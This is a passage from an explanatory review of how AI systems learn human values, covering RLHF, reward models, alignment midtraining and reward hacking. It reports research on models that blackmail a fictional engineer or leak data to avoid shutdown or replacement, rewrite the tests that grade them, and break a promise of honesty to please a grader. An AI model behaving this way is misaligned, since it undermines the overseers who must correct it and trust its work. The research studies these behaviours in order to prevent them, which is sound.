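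Two people may turn down the same job, one because the work is dishonest and the other because the office is too far away. A utility function could give the job the same low number for both. But if the office moves nearby, only one will change her mind, and a machine that has learned only the number can't predict which. A designer could include distance and honesty in the job's description, but she would first have to know that these were the reasons.

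Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They propose that a general assistant instead follow norms suited to its role. In their view, the people a system affects should negotiate its norms, and different systems should follow different ones. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find out what a colleague earns. A system that only satisfied its user's preferences would look for the figure, while a good assistant would refuse.

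Their proposal also addresses a danger that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If a machine maximises its estimate of what a person values, and the person makes mistakes, the machine can often do better by taking the decision away from her. It might lock up Anna's cake because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that she will regret eating it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not include a concept of self-determination. An assistant's role normally includes respecting other people's decisions, even some bad ones.

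But a system would still have to learn the norms. If it tried to infer them from how assistants behave, it would again have to separate the norms from people's failures to follow them. Norms have one advantage over private wishes, because people write them down, argue about them and criticise those who break them. The article sets out a research programme and doesn't test a system trained this way.

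Shah also wanted systems to do particular jobs as people meant them, without maximising a complete statement of human values. His plan differs most from this one when a user clearly means something that the system's role forbids.

### Building houses together

The best recent evidence for learning goals through interaction comes from a version of the building game Minecraft. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, a person sees the blueprint of a house, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the blueprint. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The reward is +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

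An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. It wasn't given the goal, most of its early attempts were wrong, and leaving the blocks alone was the safest way to avoid negative reward. In AssistanceZero, the researchers' own algorithm, a network predicts the blueprint and the person's next move, and a separate tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With the same simulated partner, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

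The search mattered only during training. When the researchers switched it off afterwards, the network did just as well without it.

Training the assistant required a simulated person who made realistic mistakes, so the researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with the recordings. People working alone finished 42% of a house in five minutes. A model trained only to maximise reward, with some randomness, finished 96%, so the usual assumption that people are noisily rational was badly wrong even for this simple task. A model that only imitated people finished 17%. They chose a model that combined imitation with search, which finished 44%.

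They then compared assistants trained in different ways, using that model as the person:

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what a builder does next | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained on examples from an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the last assistant than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert examples and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others itself.

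The experiment gets round Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by giving each participant a blueprint to copy. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could learn how people pursue it, including the mistakes they make. The assistant could then use this knowledge to infer goals it didn't know. But researchers can't assign people their values the way they assigned blueprints, and someone's mistakes in copying a house may not help a machine much in predicting her mistakes in choosing a career.

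The results also don't count against Shah's plan. The network that learned to predict builders was trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions, which are nothing like the text used to train a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full training on human feedback, because that was hard to apply to the game.

They suggest using language models in future assistance games. One model would play a user with a task unknown to the assistant, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant could earn more reward by asking questions, and fooling the user wouldn't help if the judge noticed. Much of the model of human behaviour would come from text.

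### Getting the assumptions from text

Armstrong also came to see text as a source of the missing assumptions. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, he discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's objection that it would be ridiculous to suppose Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but added that he had tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes failed. An observer needs the context to tell the two cases apart, and can't learn what the context means from the chess moves.

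Armstrong gave GPT-3 two stories in which Kasparov makes the same slightly weak move. In one he is playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. In the other he is playing his daughter to encourage her, and it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. Armstrong concluded that language models have absorbed people's assumptions about each other's motives from their writing, and that a machine could use these assumptions to infer goals from behaviour.

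A few stories with obvious answers are weak evidence. Armstrong also warned that a system may use a word like "flourishing" correctly in text without connecting it to the right things in the world, and that people have no agreed definition of such words for situations nobody has faced yet.

The same idea could help when people misunderstand the behaviour they are judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators gave it good ratings when it was only between the camera and the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a machine should treat such feedback as a rating of what the evaluator believed had happened. The good rating would then reward grasping the ball rather than only appearing to grasp it.

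Lang and Forré treat a rating as a sum over features of the behaviour, where each feature's importance is multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Given those beliefs, a machine can often solve for the importance of each feature. But if an evaluator sees only closed boxes and always assumes that the contents are intact, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds damage. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest building the model of her beliefs from a pretrained model, but they haven't tested this.

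Pretraining alone may not make these assumptions usable. A reader who repeated Armstrong's chess questions got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The original pretrained version gave a wide range of imaginative answers that did not help show what Kasparov wanted.

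## Values in pretrained models: what the text supplies and what reward adds

Training on human feedback, which made GPT-3's answers about Kasparov more useful, usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second network supplies the reward for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is tactful.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to a colleague who has missed a deadline, one tactful and one blunt. People are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten, but they can usually say which of two replies they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The usual training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that

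P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the tactful reply scores 2 and the blunt one 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers the tactful one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.13 if she prefers the tactful reply and 2.13 if she prefers the blunt one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the comparisons. Adding 5 to every score would not change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores.

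This is the Boltzmann model from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a choice between two texts, and it has the same weakness. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher.

A hundred thousand comparisons are too few to teach a network English from scratch, let alone how to behave, so developers build the reward model from a trained language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score. The comparisons then only have to teach the model how to use what it has already learned.

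### How far reward can move a model

The developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty for leaving human play. The usual aim is to maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(new probability / starting probability). This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large β makes drift expensive. (This is a different β from the one that described how reliably a person chooses.)

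Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution, though their β is the inverse of this one:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt reply 90% of the time and a tactful one 10% of the time, the blunt reply has a reward of 0 and the tactful one a reward of 1, and β = 0.5. The blunt reply keeps its weight of 0.9, while the tactful one gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Z is their sum, 1.64, so the tactful reply's new probability is 0.74 / 1.64, or about 45%.

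The model stops there because going further would cost more in drift than it gains in reward:

| Share of tactful replies | Average reward | Penalty for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

If the starting model would write an even better reply once in a million attempts, a reward of 2 would raise that reply's probability to only about 33 in a million. A smaller β allows larger changes. At β = 0.1, the probability of the tactful reply in the example would rise from 10% to more than 99.9%. But a reply that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero for any β.

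The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches. In both cases, reward changes the probabilities learned in pretraining. Shah gave reward a similar role in 2021, when he compared reward functions to loss functions.

### Love or freedom

Pretraining also affects the reward. In earlier work, Brian Christian and several of the same colleagues gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as an answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest score to "Freedom".

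To find out whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, all built on Gemma or Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, or individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion, or relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love".

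Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. On a second word list, the Llama-based models gave more weight to authority and fairness for questions about the best thing, and the Gemma-based models gave more to care, loyalty and sanctity. Answers about the worst thing fitted this pattern less well.

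The same split between agency and communion appeared in the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained. To compare those models, the researchers used the drift formula in reverse, calculating rewards from changes in probability. In the example above, the tactful reply became 4.51 times as likely and the blunt one 0.61 times as likely, so their rewards differed by 0.5 × (ln 4.51 − ln 0.61) = 1. The same calculation works for any two models if we treat them as if reward had turned one into the other. For the imaginary reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

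They also trained their own reward models starting from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through, then remained. Runs with different amounts of data suggested that overcoming most of the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model they trained from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that group had used a method designed to preserve the underlying model's language abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too.

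This is good evidence that pretrained models contain something like values and that these affect later training. Raters' choices between two replies rarely settle whether freedom matters more than love, so the network uses what it learned from text. Shah's plan relies on pretraining to fill such gaps.

But Llama and Gemma fill them differently, and there is no sign that anyone chose the difference. A developer who picks a starting model for its speed or price is also picking its values, and a reward model from the same family can reinforce them. Suppose a model starts with a 60% preference for praising someone's independence over praising her friendships, and a reward model from the same family scores praise for independence 0.3 higher. With β = 0.5, training raises the preference to 73%, although no rater expressed it.

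One-word answers are a narrow test, though Christian and colleagues report that high-scoring answers of several words showed the same pattern in the earlier work. A preference for freedom over love is not a defect, and they didn't measure how much the difference changes the advice an assistant gives.

### What a model expects of an AI

Pretraining text describes what AI systems do as well as what people want, and much of the text about AI systems describes machines that lie to their makers or refuse to be switched off. A network that learns to predict such text may then predict that an "AI assistant" behaves this way, and do the same when developers give it that role.

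Developers could try to change the pretraining text. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining by marking passages as good or bad, so that a model could learn from bad text without producing it by default. Christian and colleagues cite that work as showing better results than adding the preferences after pretraining.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of text about AI by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The first model received ordinary text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9% of the web text to remove most documents that mentioned AI. The third and fourth received ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles,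 stories and textbook chapters. The third model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved when they had something to gain, and the fourth's described systems that behaved well in the same situations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had based the artificial documents on the 2,671 questions that came from articles and interviews, and held out the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

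| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first and third rows could partly reflect models with no firm tendency either way. The last row is much clearer. About 2,800 documents were written for each article question, which made those questions almost a test of memory, but the good behaviour carried over to textbook questions that had no documents of their own. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

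All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons. For the comparisons, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. This post-training did not erase the effect of pretraining. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with good examples.

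After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs surprisingly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has learned to represent it clearly. The model given good examples got slightly worse in post-training, perhaps because that training focused on refusing harmful requests and hardly dealt with deception or the pursuit of power.

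Most of the benefit came from documents in midtraining alone, the last tenth of the text. A developer could therefore get most of it by repeating only midtraining instead of a full run, which took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Adding the reasons later

Several groups used midtraining in 2026 to teach models about values before post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the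 second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The same kind of ambiguity arose with the robot that borrows tools. Here, the text determined which rule the model learned, so pretraining-style documents can supply the kind of inductive bias Xuan wanted. They supply it through reasons written in ordinary English, whereas Xuan had looked to temporal logic formulas.

Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case. In a simulated company, a model that handled email discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took harmful actions in 68% of cases. After training on documents about its intended values and on example conversations, it did so in 5%. Training it on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rate only to 48%. On a newer Qwen model, though, training on enough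 examples with written reasoning worked about as well as the method that included the documents. Both methods brought the rate close to zero, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped.

Anthropic found a similar effect in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why an earlier Claude model had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that its safety training had covered mainly conversations, so when it had to use tools, it fell back on how AIs behave in stories. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out Claude's values, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

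OpenAI got much weaker results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a team led by Korbak trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about good AIs and another on documents about bad AIs, both from Tice and colleagues' collection. They did not train a third version on these documents. The team then used verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming to train all three to reason, with no safety training.

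On questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the three versions came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversations, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and usually as well as or better than the third. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as attempting impossible programming tasks without cheating, the average scores of the three didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make AI safety more salient to a model, which would help it learn good behaviour later. It says such documents might also make a model better at noticing that it is being tested.

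The results don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues trained on examples of the intended behaviour after the documents, while OpenAI deliberately left that step out. Anthropic's documents described the character that the rest of Claude's training was meant to produce, whereas OpenAI's were stories about AIs in general. The documents seem to work best when later training aims at the same behaviour, but it's unclear what happens when it doesn't.

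### A little training in the other direction

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI clerk that assigns trading runs to ships' crews in an invented world. The clerk can either follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the fewest runs that year, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who followed the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

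When the two choices differed, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy that had read about clerks who saved money chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. So far, this repeats the cheese result on a larger model.

The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that the clerk picked the cheapest crew even though the charter required another. After this change, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect: the other model chose the cheaper crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

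With the original examples, the model kept following the charter even when the charter's crew cost much more. When 2% of the examples were changed, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. This small change was enough to move the model from something like the rule of a robot that does what it promised to something like the rule of one that does so unless the cost is too high.

In the same study, researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that later examples don't cover. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. Training on documents about all seven raised the model's success on the missing two from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank further when the documents described these clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, models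 became less likely to use the omitted rules as training on the examples continued.

The charter documents also had less effect when reward replaced the examples. Baines and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma. The documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task from reward, without written reasoning.

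In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that unrelated training can also remove a value. A small Llama model trained on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

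These settings were small or artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once. They expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones. But real post-training data contain mistakes, and if 2% of examples can reverse a motive, a developer can't rely on documents to correct a reward that sometimes favours the wrong behaviour.

### Knowing and acting

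After the 2% change, the charter model still recited the charter, and its answers about its preferences favored rules over profit about as often as before. An ordinary conversation would not have revealed that it now usually picked the cheapest crew. In the experiments with reward and written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers can't yet tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

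In a well-known 2023 debate about this gap, Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 had weakened an old reason for expecting AI to go wrong. Writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to specify a function that judges outcomes as people do, and GPT-4 could already judge ordinary cases about as well as most people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that the difficulty was getting a capable system to care about human values, and that they had never doubted it would understand them.

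Barnett had anticipated this reply and made a narrower claim, that a model people can question about any outcome is a specification they can use, whether or not it cares about anything. That seems right for familiar cases, and it removes one obstacle to Shah's plan. Yudkowsky's side was right that another remains, because somebody still has to train a system to act on the model's judgements, including in situations where those judgements are unreliable.

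Later work supports Barnett on knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four models that had only been pretrained. When asked directly whether a moral claim was true, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the smallest Llama did barely better than chance. The researchers then used a method that needs no human answers. It starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them to find a set without contradictions in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. The final labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models.

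On a second collection of questions, the smallest Llama rose from 65% to 86% on everyday morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant. The method finds only ideas that are already prominent in the model, and these may be closer to what people would say than to what is right. Both sets of labels came from particular people. The writers of the second were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so agreement with them doesn't show that a model knows what everyone values.

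Teaching a model about good behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way. In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind described training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a set of good traits. Early versions of the model could list the traits better than before but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training on example conversations changed behaviour more. Combining the conversations with documents often helped further, though the researchers spent weeks getting the documents to work at all.

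A model can also learn the wrong lesson from examples. To encourage good judgement about when to act, the researchers wrote conversations in which the model asked users to clarify vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?".

Anthropic found that training on examples of ethical behaviour worked better when the examples included the model's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Because these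 conversations were less like the test, this result makes it more likely that the model learned something general.

### Principles that a model can read

Reward models learn values from people's choices between answers, without a record of the reasons for those choices. Developers can instead write the values down and have a pretrained model apply them. Anthropic described one version of this method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. A model reads two answers and a principle, such as "choose the reply that is more honest", and picks the answer that better fits the principle. The reward model then learns from these choices instead of human comparisons.

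Suppose the principle is one English sentence, and the judging model assigns an 80% probability that reply A follows it better than reply B. In the comparison formula, A's reward is then higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.5, this difference multiplies the odds of A by 16, which would raise its probability from 10% to 64%.

Shah wanted to avoid stating human values explicitly, but this method requires an explicit statement. The statement can be short because it relies on the model to interpret words like "honest". Xuan argued that reward functions are poor at recording people's reasons, but a written principle can include those reasons.

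Explaining the reasons for rules appears to help. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. With only the rules, the older Qwen model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The subrules reduced this to 12%, and the explanations to 2%. The difference was smaller on the newer Qwen, which rarely did this even with only the rules.

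The most useful step in Anthropic's advice conversations also depended on a written text. After drafting a response, Claude Sonnet 4 reread the conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. Training on the rewritten answers left a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, compared with 19% for training on the drafts. So the model could recognise a better answer when given the principle but didn't write one at first, and much of the benefit came from getting it to use that judgement. Anthropic used the answers as examples to imitate in this experiment, and reports similar effects when it used the same questions with reward.

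The researchers tried selecting good transcripts using scores from Anthropic's ordinary reward model at the time, but got worse results than with a language model instructed to check for the unethical action. They think the reward model had not learned what good behaviour looks like in such situations.

Training a model to follow one value can also change how it behaves on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 of them, and measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when following each value predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. People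 editing a list of principles therefore can't tell from the wording what else the training will change.

In 2026, OpenAI rewarded several beneficial traits directly and reported that this improved behaviour more broadly. It described the traits as a starting point for research and left wider public debate to settle which values AI should have.

That debate is easier to have about a written text than about a reward model, because anyone can read the text and object to it. But the text's effect depends on how the model applying it interprets it. Suppose the principle is "treat colleagues well" and a colleague has fallen behind. A model that gives more weight to freedom may reward an assistant for leaving her to manage her own work, while one that gives more weight to love may reward the assistant for asking whether she is all right.

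## When models learn to pursue the score: reward hacking

A developer who uses reward only as a training signal doesn't have to state everything people value, but training will also strengthen any behavior the signal rewards by mistake. If the rater who scores the office assistant sees only a photograph of the cleared desk, filing the papers and stuffing them into a drawer earn the same score, so training makes both more likely.

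Reward hacking occurs when a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The clearest cases come from programming, where a set of tests serves as a proxy for the real task. If the tests use only three lists, a model asked to write a sorting program can instead write one that recognises those lists and prints the expected answers.

How much a model learns to use such a trick depends on how hard the problem is to solve honestly. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and cheats successfully in 1%, and that both earn a reward of 1. Under the drift-penalty formula with β = 0.1, after training, about 95% of attempts are honest solutions and 5% are cheats. If the problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, the same training raises cheating from 1% to more than 99% of attempts, because nothing else earns a reward.

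### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained on reward don't generally end up wanting it. So a model that cheats on a test may not want the score, even if it seems to.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the robot's network. The network was processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrived, so the adjustment strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later find out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to press the button. A clever robot might even avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot care more about buttons and less about rubbish.

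Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argued that training need not produce such agents, because it selects for everything that comes with the reward just as strongly as for the reward itself. If the bin was the only red object in training, the robot could equally have learned to approach red things. Human evolution also shows that selecting for an outcome need not produce agents that pursue it, since people were selected for passing on their genes and many use contraception.

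Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action. Turner pointed out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. People also leave some actions untried, and they avoid addiction by never taking the drug that would cause it.

Turner concluded that reward strengthens some behaviours and doesn't express how good an outcome is. This is Shah's idea of reward as a training signal, with the added warning that what an agent ends up pursuing depends on what its network was doing when the reward arrived. The Sokoban agent fits this account because its preference among routes only roughly matched its reward.

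### Why a language model may be different

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the results of its actions. An agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring, then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, looks much more like a reward optimiser.

Even that agent may not pursue reward itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, explains in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* that such agents usually judge plans with a learned estimate of value. Someone who refuses an addictive drug acts on such an estimate, even though the drug would trigger plenty of reward in the brain. The estimate can differ from the reward whenever the agent considers a plan unlike those it has tried.

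Pretraining creates a more serious problem for Turner's argument. His robot was thinking about rubbish when it earned its rewards, but a language model has already read about exams, graders and AI systems that chase reward. If its reasoning contains "the grader probably checks the file name" and the answer scores well, training strengthens that thought by the mechanism Turner described. Training on varied tasks adds to the effect, as Turner noted. Solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except that both earn reward, so thoughts about reward could be useful in both.

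Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed pretrained models. By the end of 2025 he considered this a gap in the essay and thought reward-seeking more likely than he had before. But he denied that reward hacking refuted his argument. A model that prints the expected answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, whereas a reward optimiser would pursue the reward number itself and might try to overwrite it. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model that could rewrite its own reward code did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

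That is good evidence that models rarely tamper with their reward. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that leaves the reward code alone still chooses each action for the score it will bring. Turner acknowledged that this is hard to test, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A critic of the essay argued the opposite, that language models hack because they optimise reward. To settle this, researchers need situations where the motives lead to different actions.

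### Doing the task, repeating a trick or following the grader

Suppose a model has learned to write programs from a reward for passing tests, and some of the tests were easy to fool. It may have learned any of three things:

| What the model learned | When a familiar trick fools the tests | When it finds out that the grader now catches the trick |
|---|---|---|
| To do the task | Writes a proper program | Writes a proper program |
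| To use the trick | Uses the trick | Still uses the trick, until more training removes it |
| To do whatever earns reward | Uses the trick | Looks for something else that scores well |

Real models can be mixtures of these, and the mixture may differ between a chat and a programming task.

In the experiments described in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model in training learned, without being prompted, to rewrite the tests that graded its code. Its first attempts failed, and it went back to solving problems properly for a while before it tried again and succeeded. This behavior alone doesn't show whether the model had learned a single habit that earned reward or had begun to attend to whatever the grader rewards.

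Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code while users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking was a difference:

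gap = how often a copy uses the style when the grader wants it and users don't − how often a copy uses it when users want it and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's, because a helpful model that reads only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. The documents also never described how AI systems respond to graders, so the model had no behaviour to copy. As a check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

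They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that rewarded ability, without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the later versions followed the grader more on average. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the gap changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more suggestible.

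One experiment comes close to testing Xuan's example of promises. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading each set of documents.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
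|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Under the first set of documents, the odds that the early version broke its promise were about twice as high, and the odds for the late version were about 68 times as high. The late version had already broken its promise at roughly the 87% rate before it read any documents.

The model seems to have had the concept of a promise, which Xuan had feared it would lack, since its reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. How it used the concept depended on what it had learned about the grader. Shah's caveat about GPT-3, that knowing common sense is different from acting on it, describes this result better than Xuan's prediction does.

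The figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because these versions had no safety training. Both sets of documents also made the early version more honest than usual, perhaps just by mentioning honesty so often. Højmark and colleagues count any model that follows its grader as reward-seeking, even if it does so to protect some other goal. Their result shows that the models learned more than a collection of tricks, but it doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, which Turner thought unlikely.

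A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to follow the grader's preferences. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat had taught the model something about graders that also affected its choice between quotation marks.

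Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect grader-seeking. On tasks designed to bring it out, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also report an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the network's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Like the edits to the Sokoban agent's plans, this intervention provides better evidence than what the model writes.

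### How cheating on tests spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that cheats on programming tests can also do much more serious harm than the cheating, which would be a nuisance on its own.

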